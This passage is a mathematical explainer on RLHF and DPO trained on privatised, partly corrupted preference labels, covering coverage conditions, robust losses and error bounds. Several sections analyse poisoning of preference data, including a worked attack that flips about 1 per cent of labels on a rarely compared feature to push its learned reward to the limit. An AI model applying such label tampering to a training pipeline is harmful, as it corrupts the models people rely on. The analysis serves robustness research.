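where J(π; θ) is the average reward of π if θ were the true parameter and π_b is a fixed baseline policy. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case score.

The baseline is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two answers whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparisons between them give no information about the value of the first feature, so the uncertainty about either answer's own reward is unlimited. But the first feature cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the uncertainty about the difference is modest. Zhu and colleagues suggest subtracting the most common feature vector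 in the data as a rule of thumb, whereas Zhou and colleagues subtract the average features of a baseline policy and give a criterion for choosing it.

The proof that pessimism works is short. As long as θ* is in the confidence set:

1. The worst-case score of the chosen policy π̂ is no higher than its true lead over the baseline, because the minimum includes θ*.
2. That score is at least as high as the worst-case score of any comparison policy π†, because π̂ has the best score of all.
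3. The gap J(π†) − J(π̂) is therefore at most the difference between π†'s true lead over the baseline and π†'s own worst-case lead.

After the third step, the chosen policy π̂ no longer appears in the bound, so only uncertainty about the comparison policy affects it. The true parameter and the worst-case parameter are each within Γ of θ̂, so they are at most 2Γ apart. The gap is therefore at most 2Γ times a factor that depends on how well the data cover the difference between π† and π_b.

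Corruption makes Γ harder to choose. The set must contain θ* despite the tampering, so the learner needs an upper bound on α. In the bounds of Zhou and colleagues, the radius is also larger when tampering follows the privacy noise. The estimator itself can be computed without knowing a bound on α or whether the tampering came before or after the noise.

### The relative condition number

The coverage factor becomes easier to interpret through the relative condition number. For policies π₁ and π₂, let M(π₁, π₂) be the average of ψψᵀ, where ψ = φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′) and the answers a and a′ come independently from π₁ and π₂. Then

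κ(π†, π_b) = max over w of [wᵀM(π†, π_b)w / wᵀM(π_ref, π_ref)w].

The numerator measures how much the comparison policy and the baseline differ in direction w. The denominator measures how much the collected pairs differ in that direction, assuming both answers in each pair come from the starting model. A large κ means that the dataset contains little of the information needed to judge π†. Zhou and colleagues show that the pessimistic policy's gap is at most 2√3 · Γ · √(d · κ(π†, π_b)) if λ is at least of order (d/n) ln(n/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

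In the two-feature example, with a baseline that always gives the plain answer,

- κ is about 2 for a policy that always gives the cautious answer
- κ is about 51 for a policy that always gives the detailed answer.

The guarantee is therefore about five times weaker against the detailed policy. If chance were the only source of error, making up the difference would take about 25 times as many labels. Poor coverage also multiplies the bias floor. If the dataset contained no detailed answers, κ would be infinite for the detailed policy but still 2 for the cautious one, so the learner could still guarantee results nearly as good as the cautious policy's.

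### Why DPO needs wider coverage

DPO turns its estimate directly into a policy and never forms a confidence set. Zhou and colleagues bound its gap relative to the best penalised policy as follows:

1. The gap is at most a constant times βB times the total variation distance between the learned and the best penalised policies, because policies that give nearly the same answers earn nearly the same reward. B here limits the policy parameter.
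2. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2). KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of two policies' probabilities, which is also the quantity that the RLHF penalty restrains.
3. For log-linear policies, KL = ½eᵀAe, where e is the error in the policy parameter and A is the covariance of the features under some policy between the two.
4. Nobody knows which intermediate policy this is, so the bound must allow for the worst one in the class Π. This introduces κ_Π, the largest value of κ(π, π) over all policies in Π.

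The error in the policy parameter is (θ̂ − θ*)/β, so β cancels, and the gap is at most a constant times B · √κ_Π · Γ. In the example, κ_Π is about 25 because the class includes policies that split their answers between plain and detailed. It remains about 25 even if the best policy never gives a detailed answer. Theorists call the two requirements single-policy and all-policy coverage.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO needs broad coverage, so the requirement is not just an artifact of a weak proof. Its counterexample has three answers, and the starting model gives only the first two. A policy can match the true rewards of those two with a small error √ε on each and still sometimes give the third. With β = 0.1 and an error of 0.01, it can do so about 10 per cent of the time. Because the starting model never gives the third answer, the KL divergence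 is infinite, and so is the loss under an objective that includes the KL penalty.

Zhou and colleagues measure only reward, and on that measure the loss in this counterexample would be at most a tenth of the range of rewards. A worse outcome is possible because DPO's training loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared answers, so a policy could keep that ratio exactly right and still give the third answer 99 per cent of the time. Song and colleagues rule this out by assumption to make their result stronger. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) raise the doubt about the counterexample that training might not find such policies. In the log-linear model, gradient descent that starts from π_ref would not change a parameter about which the data give no information, though it might in a neural network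 that shares weights between answers.

The comparison also makes RLHF look better than it is in practice, because developers do not run the pessimistic algorithm, which Song and colleagues note is computationally intractable at the scale of language models. Ordinary RLHF relies instead on the KL penalty, computed on answers that the policy itself generates. If the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, this penalty keeps the divergence from the starting model below 2R′/β, so the data need to cover only policies within that distance. This condition can still be hard to meet. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20, which allows a policy to give one answer hundreds of millions of times as often as the starting model does. Song and colleagues conjecture that ordinary RLHF cannot succeed with single-policy coverage alone.

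They also tested a version of DPO with an added KL penalty on the model's own answers. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summaries, the divergence from the starting model fell from 69 to 49, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44 to 50.5 per cent. This suggests that DPO's poor control outside the dataset is a weakness in practice as well as in theory.

### What the assumptions exclude

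**Fixed, known features.** Zhu and colleagues obtain φ by removing the last layer of a pre-trained model, and they acknowledge that the developers of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, also trained the layers below. The assumption is accurate for a reward model in which only the last layer is trained, but much less accurate for DPO. A log-linear policy divides by a sum over all possible answers, about 10⁴⁷⁰ of them for answers of 100 tokens (word fragments) and a vocabulary of 50,000. Real language models instead normalise each token's probability separately, given the tokens before it. Once two answers diverge, these normalising factors differ and no longer cancel, so step 1 of the DPO derivation fails.

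Shi and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO can need different numbers of labels. In a two-token task where only k of the d reward features matter, a reward model's squared error with n labels can fall to the order of k log(d)/n, while DPO's is at least of order d/n. DPO does worse because its token-by-token policy must also learn what each first token makes likely later, which obscures the reward's dependence on only a few features. When they trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, the reward model learned preferences better than DPO as the data became scarce. These experiments are small, but they agree with the theory that the reward model needs less data.

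**Bounded parameters.** When feature differences have length at most 1, no answer can lead another by more than B. This excludes comparisons on which everybody agrees, such as a correct sum against gibberish, because σ reaches 1 only at an infinite lead. Large values of B are allowed, but they loosen the error bounds, which contain the factor 1/γ = 2 + e^B + e^(−B). The factor is about 5 at B = 1, 150 at B = 5 and 22,000 at B = 10. It grows because the sigmoid is flat at large leads. Leads of 5 and 6 both produce over 99 per cent agreement, so labels hardly distinguish them. Developers can bound a reward model's scores by clipping them. Song and colleagues observe that DPO has no equally natural limit, because its implicit reward is the logarithm of a probability ratio.

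A single reward function cannot represent cyclic preferences, and it can also misrepresent a divided population. Suppose one answer's reward is 3 higher than the other's for half the annotators and 1 lower for the rest. Its average lead is 1, but 61 per cent of the pooled labels favour it, so the regression estimates a lead of 0.45. The estimate is wrong even though each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and the labels contain no privacy noise or corruption.

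**Realisability** requires the true reward, or the best penalised policy, to belong to the assumed class. If no feature records whether a cited source exists, no choice of θ can reward honest citation. Shi and colleagues compared RLHF and DPO with unlimited data when this assumption fails. If only the policy class is too narrow, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better. The reverse holds if only the reward class is too narrow. If both are too narrow but represent the same reward differences, as linear rewards and log-linear policies with shared features do, the methods perform equally. Agreement between RLHF and DPO is therefore not evidence that the features are adequate.

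Gopalan and colleagues give an example of the harm. Three answers have rewards 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has one parameter, θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The starting model has θ = 0 and gives each answer equally often, so coverage is perfect. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO correctly learns to favour the first over the third by raising θ, but this also makes the second answer, the best one, less likely. At β = 1 its probability falls from 33 to 9 per cent, and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.85, even with unlimited, uncorrupted labels. An RLHF learner with a more flexible reward model would identify the second answer as the best and lower θ instead.

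### When DPO and RLHF stop being equivalent

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence depends on the starting model even without these problems. Suppose the starting model gives the worse of two answers 100 times as often as the better one, the better one's reward is higher by 0.2, and β = 0.1. The best penalised policy multiplies the better answer's relative odds by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so it still gives the worse answer about 14 times as often. In general, the best penalised policy favours the better answer only if

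log[π_ref(better)/π_ref(worse)] > −(reward difference)/β.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if this holds for every comparison in the data.

That conclusion is too strong if the policy class contains the best penalised policy. The formula linking rewards to log-ratios is an algebraic identity, so it holds whichever answer the policy favours. With enough honest labels and adequate coverage, DPO therefore converges to the same policy as RLHF, and Yang and colleagues say that the RLHF optimum favours the worse answer in such cases. They also say that DPO may get stuck because its gradients weaken during training. In this example, though, the weight on a correct label would fall only from 0.50 to 0.39 by the time the policy gave both answers equally often.

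Their condition affects how to interpret the guarantees. The DPO bound of Zhou and colleagues compares the learned policy with the best penalised policy, so a DPO model can have a gap of zero and still usually give the worse answer to some prompts. The pessimistic RLHF bound allows comparison with any policy the data cover, including one that always gives the better answer.

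## How can a learner undo the privacy noise?

Under the linear assumptions, RLHF and DPO both estimate the same coefficients from comparisons, and randomised response flips some of the comparison labels. The learner can correct for these flips in the training loss, and researchers have studied three losses that do so: a debiased log loss, the likelihood of the randomised labels, and a square loss. All three are near-optimal if the labels are private and nobody has tampered with them. They differ in how easy they are to minimise and in how much one false label can change them.

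Let h be the model's estimate of how far a₁'s reward exceeds a₀'s. In the linear reward model, h = ⟨θ, u⟩, and in DPO, h is β times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. The model predicts that an honest person prefers a₁ with probability P = σ(h). The learner knows ε and receives z, the randomised version of the true label y. The examples below use ε = 1, which flips 26.9 per cent of labels, and a model with P = 0.8, so h = 1.39.

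A learner who ignores the noise usually gets the direction of a preference right but understates its strength. If 70 per cent of people prefer a₁, about 59 per cent of the reports are for it, and a model fitted to those reports estimates a reward difference of 0.37 instead of 0.85. Large differences shrink proportionally more than small ones, so multiplying every coefficient by the same number would not correct a linear reward model.

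### Correcting the label

The ordinary log loss for one comparison is

log(1 + e^h) − y·h.

The label appears only once, multiplied by h. The learner can therefore replace y with any number that equals y on average, such as

ŷ = (z + σ(ε) − 1) · c(ε).

Here σ(ε) is the probability that randomised response leaves a label unchanged, so c(ε) = 1/(2σ(ε) − 1). The correction is the same shift and stretch used for a survey percentage. At ε = 1, it changes a received label of 1 to about 1.58 and a 0 to about −0.58. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) introduced a debiased loss of this kind in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, and Zhou and colleagues later put it in the form used here. The corrected label equals the true label y on average, and the loss is linear in the label, so for every h the average debiased loss equals the ordinary loss on the true label.

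In the example, the debiased loss is −0.58 if the learner receives a 1 and 2.42 if it receives a 0. When the true label is 1, the learner receives a 1 with probability 0.731, so the debiased loss averages 0.731 × (−0.58) + 0.269 × 2.42 = 0.22. The ordinary loss on the true label is −ln 0.8, which is also 0.22.

The debiased loss is convex in h (its curve bends upwards everywhere) whatever labels arrive, because the label affects only its slope. In the linear model, gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one. However, the loss on a single label has no lower limit. After a received 1, the corrected label exceeds 1, so the loss keeps falling as h grows. The linear theory avoids this problem by bounding the parameters. A neural network flexible enough to fit each comparison separately could in principle keep lowering its training loss forever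 by memorising noisy labels.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the correction directly to DPO. Their algorithm, rDPO, assumes that labels flip at random with a known probability p. If L(z) is the ordinary DPO loss on the received label and L(1 − z) the loss on the opposite label, the rDPO loss is

[(1 − p)L(z) − pL(1 − z)] / (1 − 2p).

Setting p = 1/(e^ε + 1) and substituting log(1 + e^h) − zh for L(z) gives

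log(1 + e^h) − h(z − p)/(1 − 2p),

which is exactly the debiased log loss. At ε = 1, rDPO takes 1.58 times the loss on the received label and subtracts 0.58 times the loss on the opposite one.

In the example, the ordinary DPO gradient pushes the model towards a₁ with weight 0.2 after a received 1 and towards a₀ with weight 0.8 after a received 0. rDPO adds 0.58 to both weights, so correct and incorrect labels both produce larger steps. If the true label is 1, the average push under rDPO is 0.731 × 0.78 − 0.269 × 1.38 = 0.2 towards a₁, the same as under DPO with the true label. For the same true label, ordinary DPO with randomised labels gives an average push of 0.07 towards a₀.

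An older method, conservative DPO (cDPO), uses the same two terms but adds the second instead of subtracting it, giving (1 − p)L(z) + pL(1 − z). This is label smoothing, a common way to stop classifiers from becoming overconfident, and it does not undo random flips. If 70 per cent of people prefer a₁, ordinary DPO fitted to randomised labels at ε = 1 settles at 59 per cent, while cDPO settles at 54 per cent because it shrinks the preference towards 50 per cent a second time.

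The similar names could cause mistakes. TRL, an open-source training library from Hugging Face, includes rDPO. Zhou and colleagues selected it in their 2025 experiments by setting the loss type to "robust" and the label-smoothing parameter to the flip rate, 1/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 1, the parameter should therefore be 0.269, not 1.

The same weighted difference debiases any loss, so Chowdhury and colleagues extend it to reward-model training and to alternatives to DPO that use hinge or square losses. Their bound implies that, with good coverage, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels as DPO needs on clean data. This is c(ε)², the same factor as in the survey example.

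### Correcting the prediction

The learner can also leave the labels alone and adjust the model's predictions. If the model gives the received label probability P_z before the noise, it should expect to receive that label with probability (2σ(ε) − 1)P_z + 1 − σ(ε). The private likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of this:

−log[(2σ(ε) − 1)P_z + 1 − σ(ε)].

In the example, the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.8 before the noise and 0.64 after it, so the loss for a received 1 is 0.45. The predicted probability of a 0 is 0.2 before the noise and 0.36 after it, so the loss for a received 0 is 1.02.

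The rDPO paper objects that this loss is biased. It is, since its average when the true label is 1 is 0.60 rather than 0.22. However, a learner needs the average loss to be smallest at the true model, and the private likelihood meets this requirement because it correctly describes how the received labels arise. Chowdhury and colleagues raise the same objection to cDPO, where it is more serious because the average loss is generally smallest at the wrong model.

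Chowdhury and colleagues raised another objection in their 2023 paper. Their error bound for the private likelihood shrinks at the usual rate √(d/n), but it holds only for ε > 2LB, where L limits the length of the feature vectors and B the length of θ. If both are 1, the bound does not cover ε of 2 or less, where privacy is strongest. At ε = 3, its privacy factor is (e⁵ + 1)/(e − 1), or about 87, whereas c(3) is 1.1. This weak result led them to the debiased loss, for which they proved a bound at every ε.

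The restriction is needed because the proof requires convexity. The private likelihood loss flattens out when the model strongly disagrees with the received label, because the loss accounts for the chance that the label was flipped. At ε = 1, the loss for a received label of 1 is concave wherever h is below −0.5.

### Why the private likelihood is accurate after all

Weng and colleagues showed that the weakness was in the proof and not in the loss. Their argument compares probability distributions, so it does not need convexity. Suppose that the learner chooses from a finite class Θ of models that includes the true one. The proof has three steps:

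1. **Apply the standard likelihood bound to the received labels.** Each model in Θ, after the adjustment for noise, predicts a distribution of received labels, and the true model predicts the correct one. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is the sum, over outcomes, of the squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared Hellinger distance between any model's predictions and the true ones is at most of the order of the model's excess training loss over the true model, plus log(|Θ|/δ).
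2. **Move to total variation.** The squared total variation distance is never larger than the squared Hellinger distance, so the same bound holds for it.
3. **Undo the shrinkage.** The noise adjustment divides every difference between two models' predictions by exactly c(ε). Going back to the true labels therefore multiplies the squared distance by c(ε)².

The model with the smallest training loss has no excess loss over the true model. The mean squared error of its predicted probabilities is therefore at most of order

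c(ε)² · log(|Θ|/δ)/n.

The first step works because a wrong model rarely fits many labels better than the true one does. For one label, the average square root of the likelihood ratio between a wrong model and the true one is 1 minus half their squared Hellinger distance. These factors multiply across labels, so the chance that a distant model fits better falls exponentially with the number of labels. The logarithm of |Θ| appears because the argument must cover every model in the class at once. With 1,000 models, 10,000 labels and δ = 5 per cent, this argument bounds the typical error in P by about 4.5 percentage points without privacy noise and about 18 points at ε = 0.5.

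For linear models, a quantity of order d replaces log|Θ|, up to logarithmic factors. The lemma bounds errors in probabilities, and converting them to errors in rewards brings back the large factor from the flat ends of the sigmoid. The error added by privacy cannot be much smaller. Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) prove that, for large n, every locally private estimator has a worst-case squared error of at least order d/n + d/[(e^ε − 1)²n]. This bound matches c(ε)²d/n up to a constant factor.

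Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) used the same likelihood without debiasing before Weng and colleagues did. Their paper, *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, measures performance by reward minus the KL penalty and proves a bound proportional to c(ε)²/n, with a matching lower bound. Weng and colleagues describe their guarantee as the first near-optimal one for a standard likelihood method under privacy. That claim can therefore apply only to reward without the penalty.

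Debiasing is thus unnecessary for statistical accuracy, but it still makes optimization easier in the linear model, where the debiased loss is convex and the private likelihood's loss is not. These guarantees for the private likelihood assume that the learner finds the global minimum, which gradient descent on a non-convex loss may not reach. This advantage largely disappears for neural networks, because their training problem is non-convex with either loss.

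### The square loss

The *Square χPO* method replaces the logarithm with a squared difference. With the received label written as z′ = 1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, the loss is

[2P − 1 − c(ε)z′]².

Here 2P − 1 is the model's prediction of the average true label on this new scale, and c(ε)z′ is the debiased label. The loss equals 4(P − ŷ)², so it uses the same corrected label as rDPO. In the example, the loss is (0.6 − 2.16)² = 2.45 when the received label is 1 and (0.6 + 2.16)² = 7.64 when it is 0. Its average exceeds the square loss on the true label by c(ε)² − 1, which is the same for every model and so doesn't change which model is best.

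| Loss at ε = 1 | Received 1, P = 0.8 | Received 0, P = 0.8 | Range over all P | Convex in h? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0 to ∞ | Yes |
| Debiased log loss (rDPO) | −0.58 | 2.42 | −∞ to ∞ | Yes |
| Private likelihood | 0.45 | 1.02 | 0.31 to 1.31 | No |
| Square loss | 2.45 | 7.64 | 1.35 to 10.0 | No |

The last two columns are connected because no loss can be both bounded and convex in h unless it is constant. A convex curve that is not flat must rise without limit in at least one direction. Loss sizes cannot be compared between rows, because multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not change which model minimises it. In small experiments, Weng and colleagues found similar win rates for all three corrected losses.

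### Does a bounded loss protect against false labels?

When the model is already confident about a comparison, a bounded loss limits the influence of a false label. Suppose P = 0.999 and the learner receives a 0. At ε = 1, the debiased log loss pushes h down with weight 1.58, close to its maximum. The weight is about 0.002 under the private likelihood and about 0.01 under the square loss. Comparisons share coefficients, so a strong push on one can distort predictions for many others. The limit also applies to correct labels, so a model that is confidently wrong will learn little from them.

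Weng and colleagues prove guarantees against tampering for the square loss but not for the private likelihood. They leave that case open because, they say, the log loss is unbounded, which makes the effect of Huber corruption harder to control. The ordinary log loss is unbounded, but the private likelihood's loss is bounded at any finite ε. The noise adjustment keeps every predicted probability between 1 − σ(ε) and σ(ε), so the loss lies between ln(1 + e^(−ε)) and ln(1 + e^ε). These limits differ by exactly ε, so changing one received label changes the loss by at most ε. Weng and colleagues also clip h in their offline algorithm, which would bound even the ordinary log loss.

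Under strong privacy, the private likelihood is almost the same as the square loss. Expanding the logarithm for large c(ε) gives

private likelihood ≈ [2P − 1 − c(ε)z′]² / (2c(ε)²) + a constant.

At ε = 0.5, the two sides differ by at most 0.006, while the loss varies over a range of 0.5, so one is unlikely to be much more vulnerable to tampering than the other.

A calculation for unlimited data supports this. Suppose the model class contains the truth and Huber corruption follows the privacy noise.

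1. Corruption changes the probability of each received label by at most α. The true model's average loss is then within α²/[σ(ε)(1 − σ(ε))] of the lowest that any prediction could achieve on the corrupted labels.
2. The fitted model does at least as well as the true one. Pinsker's inequality then limits how far its predictions can be from the corrupted probabilities, and hence from the honest ones.
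3. Undoing the noise multiplies this distance by c(ε). For ε up to 1, the root-mean-square error in P is at most 2.6 · c(ε)α.

If the corruption comes first, the noise shrinks its effect before the learner sees the labels, and the limit is 2.6α. Apart from constants, these are the floors that Weng and colleagues prove for the square loss. The calculation does not cover finite samples, and its constant grows as privacy weakens, reaching about 6 at ε = 4. The log loss therefore remains a problem when there is little or no privacy noise.

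The loss does not strictly have to be bounded either. Zhou and colleagues can prove guarantees against tampering for the debiased log loss because their linear model limits h. A bounded loss also cannot remove the extra damage from tampering after the noise. If all the labels concern the same two answers, each of the three losses is smallest when P equals the debiased share of reports, provided that share lies between 0 and 1, so all three would reproduce the false majority in the earlier survey example.

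## What is guaranteed when labels are both private and corrupted?

The debiased log loss undoes randomised response on average, but it does not correct for falsified labels. Zhou and colleagues proved an upper bound on the resulting estimate's error when a strong adversary controls a fraction α of the n labels. Their theorems apply whether the tampering comes before or after the privacy noise. They cover both RLHF and DPO, because the two methods estimate the same kind of parameter under the linear assumptions. The error has a part that shrinks as labels accumulate and a bias floor that does not. The proven floor is c(ε) times higher if the tampering comes after the privacy noise.

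### The error in the estimated parameter

Let θ* be the true parameter (in DPO, β(θ_opt − θ_ref)), θ̂ the estimate that minimises the debiased log loss, and e = θ̂ − θ* the error. The theorem measures e by the same norm ‖e‖ as the pessimistic learner's confidence set, which is roughly the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward differences on the collected pairs. For any ε > 0, any α below one half and any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

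‖e‖ ≤ C · [F/γ + (c(ε)/γ) · √((d + ln(1/δ))/n) + B√λ],

where

- F = √α in the corruption-first order
- F = c(ε)√α in the privacy-first order.

Here d is the number of features, B is the maximum length of θ*, and C is a constant that does not depend on the other quantities. Zhou and colleagues do not compute C. The small number λ appears in the norm but not in the estimator, so the analyst can choose it freely. If λ is of order d/n, the last term shrinks as fast as the one before it.

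The remaining symbol, γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)), is the slope of the sigmoid at a lead of B, the largest lead one answer can have over another in this theorem. The sigmoid flattens at large leads, so 1/γ grows from about 5 at B = 1 to 22 at B = 3 and 150 at B = 5.

To keep the middle term constant, the learner must increase n in proportion to (c(ε)/γ)². Privacy noise therefore multiplies the number of labels needed by c(ε)² in either order, as in the survey example. The reward bound B can increase that number even more. Raising B from 1 to 3 multiplies it by 19, and raising B from 1 to 5 multiplies it by about 875.

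These figures are conservative because γ is the slope at the largest lead the assumptions allow, even if hardly any collected pair has such a lead. On close comparisons the slope is near its maximum of 1/4. But the figures are also optimistic, because Zhou and colleagues scale the feature differences to a length of at most 1 for this theorem. If only the feature vectors themselves are limited to length 1, their difference can have length 2. The largest lead is then 2B, and 1/γ becomes about 10, 405 and 22,000 for the same three values of B.

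### Where c(ε) enters the proof

The proof starts from the gradient of the debiased loss at the true parameter,

g = −(1/n) Σ [ŷᵢ − σ(⟨θ*, uᵢ⟩)] uᵢ.

Here uᵢ is the feature difference for comparison i, and ŷᵢ = c(ε)(zᵢ + σ(ε) − 1) is the corrected version of the received label zᵢ. If g were zero, θ* itself would minimise the loss. Noise and tampering make g differ from zero, and three steps turn the size of g into a limit on e:

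1. For a pair with lead h, the loss has second derivative σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), which is at least γ because no lead exceeds B. The loss at θ̂ is therefore higher than the tangent at θ* would predict, by at least (γ/2) · eᵀΣ̂e.
2. Since θ̂ minimises the loss, the loss there is no higher than at θ*. The downward slope from θ* towards θ̂ must therefore make up for the curvature, so (γ/2) · eᵀΣ̂e ≤ −gᵀe.
3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, −gᵀe is at most ‖g‖₋ · ‖e‖, where ‖g‖₋ = √(gᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹g). Solving for ‖e‖ gives a limit of a constant times ‖g‖₋/γ + B√λ.

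What remains is to bound ‖g‖₋, and this is where the order matters. In the corruption-first order, let yᵢ be the true label and ȳᵢ the label after tampering, which then goes through the randomiser. The bracket in the gradient splits into three parts:

ŷᵢ − σ(⟨θ*, uᵢ⟩) = (ŷᵢ − ȳᵢ) + (ȳᵢ − yᵢ) + (yᵢ − σ(⟨θ*, uᵢ⟩)).

The first part is privacy noise, the second is tampering, and the third is sampling error, the randomness of honest preferences. A tampered label changes the second part by 1.

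In the privacy-first order, let ỹᵢ be the honest label after randomisation, which the adversary may replace by zᵢ. Now the split is

ŷᵢ − σ(⟨θ*, uᵢ⟩) = c(ε)(zᵢ − ỹᵢ) + [c(ε)(ỹᵢ + σ(ε) − 1) − σ(⟨θ*, uᵢ⟩)].

The two proofs differ in the term c(ε)(zᵢ − ỹᵢ). The correction multiplies every received label by c(ε), so replacing a label after the noise is applied shifts the gradient c(ε) times as much. The second bracket contains both the privacy noise and the sampling error.

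Two bounds complete the proof. Privacy noise and sampling error both have mean zero, so they mostly cancel over many labels. After rescaling, noise of typical size s leaves an error of about s/√n in each of d directions, or about s√(d/n) when combined, plus a term depending on δ that covers unusually large noise. The size s is of order c(ε) for privacy noise and at most 1 for sampling error, so privacy noise dominates.

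Errors from tampering do not cancel out, because the adversary chooses the direction of every change. But the adversary can change at most αn labels, so if each changed label contributes an error of at most ζ, the squared errors add up to at most αnζ². Averaging over the dataset divides this sum by at least n, and the square root of the result is at most ζ√α. F is therefore √α when labels are corrupted before the privacy noise is added (ζ = 1) and c(ε)√α when they are corrupted afterward (ζ = c(ε)).

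When an adversary corrupts a fraction α₁ of the labels before the noise and α₂ after it, both parts appear in the gradient and the floor is of order

[√α₁ + c(ε)√α₂]/γ.

At ε = 0.5, with 1 per cent corruption at each stage, the early-corruption term in the bracket is 0.10 and the late-corruption term is 0.41. Early corruption would have to reach almost 17 per cent of labels to contribute as much as 1 per cent late corruption.

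### Why the floor contains a square root

In the survey example, changing a fraction α of labels moved the estimate by α. Here the error floor contains √α, which is much larger than α when α is small. With 1 per cent of labels corrupted, it is 0.1 instead of 0.01. A strong adversary can cause errors of this size by concentrating the corruption on a feature that few comparisons involve.

In the earlier example with plain, cautious and detailed answers, about 2 per cent of the comparisons are between a detailed answer and another kind, and the detailed answer wins about half of these. An adversary can make detailed answers lose every time by flipping those wins, which changes only 1 per cent of the dataset. The learner will then estimate the reward for detail as low as the limit B allows. The error in that coefficient does not depend on how rare the feature is. Because only 2 per cent of the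 pairs involve the feature, the root-mean-square error over all pairs is the coefficient error multiplied by √0.02, or about 0.14. Under Huber corruption, the adversary cannot target rare comparisons in this way, and sharper rates are possible.

The same attack indicates that the penalty for late tampering may be smaller than the theorem allows. At ε = 0.5, about half of the randomised reports on these comparisons favour the detailed answer. If the adversary lowers that share to 37.8 per cent, the debiased share is zero and the damage is the same as before. This requires tampering with only 0.24 per cent of the dataset, about a quarter of what the attack needed before the noise. Late tampering therefore needs c(ε) times fewer labels for the same effect, which corresponds to a floor of √(c(ε)α). The theorem's floor, c(ε)√α, would permit the same effect with c(ε)² times fewer labels. One attack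 cannot prove that the penalty is smaller, but Zhou and colleagues also suspect that a penalty of √c(ε) is achievable in this general case.

Under uniform coverage, every direction in feature space varies by at least ξ in the mean square, and the square root disappears. The proof then measures the gradient by its ordinary length. Each feature difference has length at most 1, so αn corrupted labels can move the average by at most α, or by c(ε)α if the corruption follows the noise. The curvature is at least of order γξ in every direction, and therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

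‖e‖₂ ≤ C · [F′/(γξ) + (c(ε)/(γξ)) · √(ln(1/δ)/n)],

where F′ is α for corruption-first and c(ε)α for privacy-first. This requires at least 8 ln(d/δ)/ξ labels, so that the sample covers every direction nearly as well as the population does. With d = 10, ξ = 0.1 and δ = 5 per cent, that is only 424 labels.

Uniform coverage removes the square root from the floor, but this does not always lower the floor, because ξ can be at most 1/d. When ξ = 1/d, the floor is dα/γ. A pessimistic learner's floor includes a factor of √d, and is √(dα)/γ when the relative condition number is 1. Ignoring constants, the floor under uniform coverage is lower only if α is below 1/d, which for a model with 4,096 features means corruption of less than 0.024 per cent.

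### The resulting guarantees for RLHF and DPO

The earlier conversions from parameter error to policy quality now give three guarantees. E denotes the whole bracket in the general theorem, with F chosen according to the order.

- For pessimistic RLHF, the gap to any comparison policy π† is at most C · √(d · κ(π†, π_b)) · E.
- For greedy RLHF under uniform coverage, the gap to the best policy is at most a constant times the bound on ‖e‖₂.
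- For DPO, the gap to the best penalised policy is at most C · B · √κ_Π · E.

In the DPO bound, B limits the length of the policy parameter rather than the reward parameter. The product βB replaces the reward bound, so γ becomes 1/(2 + e^(βB) + e^(−βB)) and the last term of E becomes βB√λ. Zhou and colleagues treat B as typically of order √d, in which case the DPO and pessimistic RLHF bounds differ mainly in coverage. A small β can make the DPO bound worse. With β = 0.1 and βB = 1, for example, B is 10, while √d is 3.2 for ten features. This happens because DPO divides the parameter error by β to obtain a policy, so a weak KL penalty makes the policy more sensitive to label errors.

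In the privacy-first order, c(ε) multiplies both the floor and the chance error, so the number of labels at which the two are equal does not depend on ε. With d = 10, α = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, that number is about 1,300. In the corruption-first order, c(ε) multiplies only the chance error, and with the same values and ε = 0.5 the number rises to about 22,000. Adding labels beyond these points improves the guarantee by less than a factor of two.

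### How informative are the bounds?

Suppose there are ten features, an adversary controls 1 per cent of the labels, and coverage is good, with a relative condition number of 1. Even with unlimited labels and every constant set to 1, the pessimistic RLHF bound allows the following gaps. Rewards lie between −B and B, so no gap can exceed 2B.

| Reward bound B | Largest possible gap | Floor, corruption-first | Floor, privacy-first, ε = 1 | Floor, privacy-first, ε = 0.5 |
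|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.0 | 15 | 29 |
| 5 | 10 | 48 | 103 | 194 |

Only the first row has a floor below the largest possible gap, and that floor is 80 per cent of it. With the true constants, even this floor exceeds the largest possible gap, because converting the parameter error into a gap multiplies the floor by 2√3, from 1.6 to 5.6. For a model with 4,096 features and B = 1, and with every constant set to 1, the corruption-first floor stays below the largest possible gap only if the adversary controls fewer than 4 labels in 100,000. In the Reddit dataset of about 92,000 comparisons, that means at most three labels.

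In the ten-feature example, uniform coverage gives the best possible ξ, 0.1, and lowers the corruption-first floor for the parameter error at B = 1 to about 0.5. But converting this error to a gap multiplies it by the proof's constants, which total at least 4, giving just over 2. At ε = 0.5, the privacy-first floor is 2.1 before any constants are applied.

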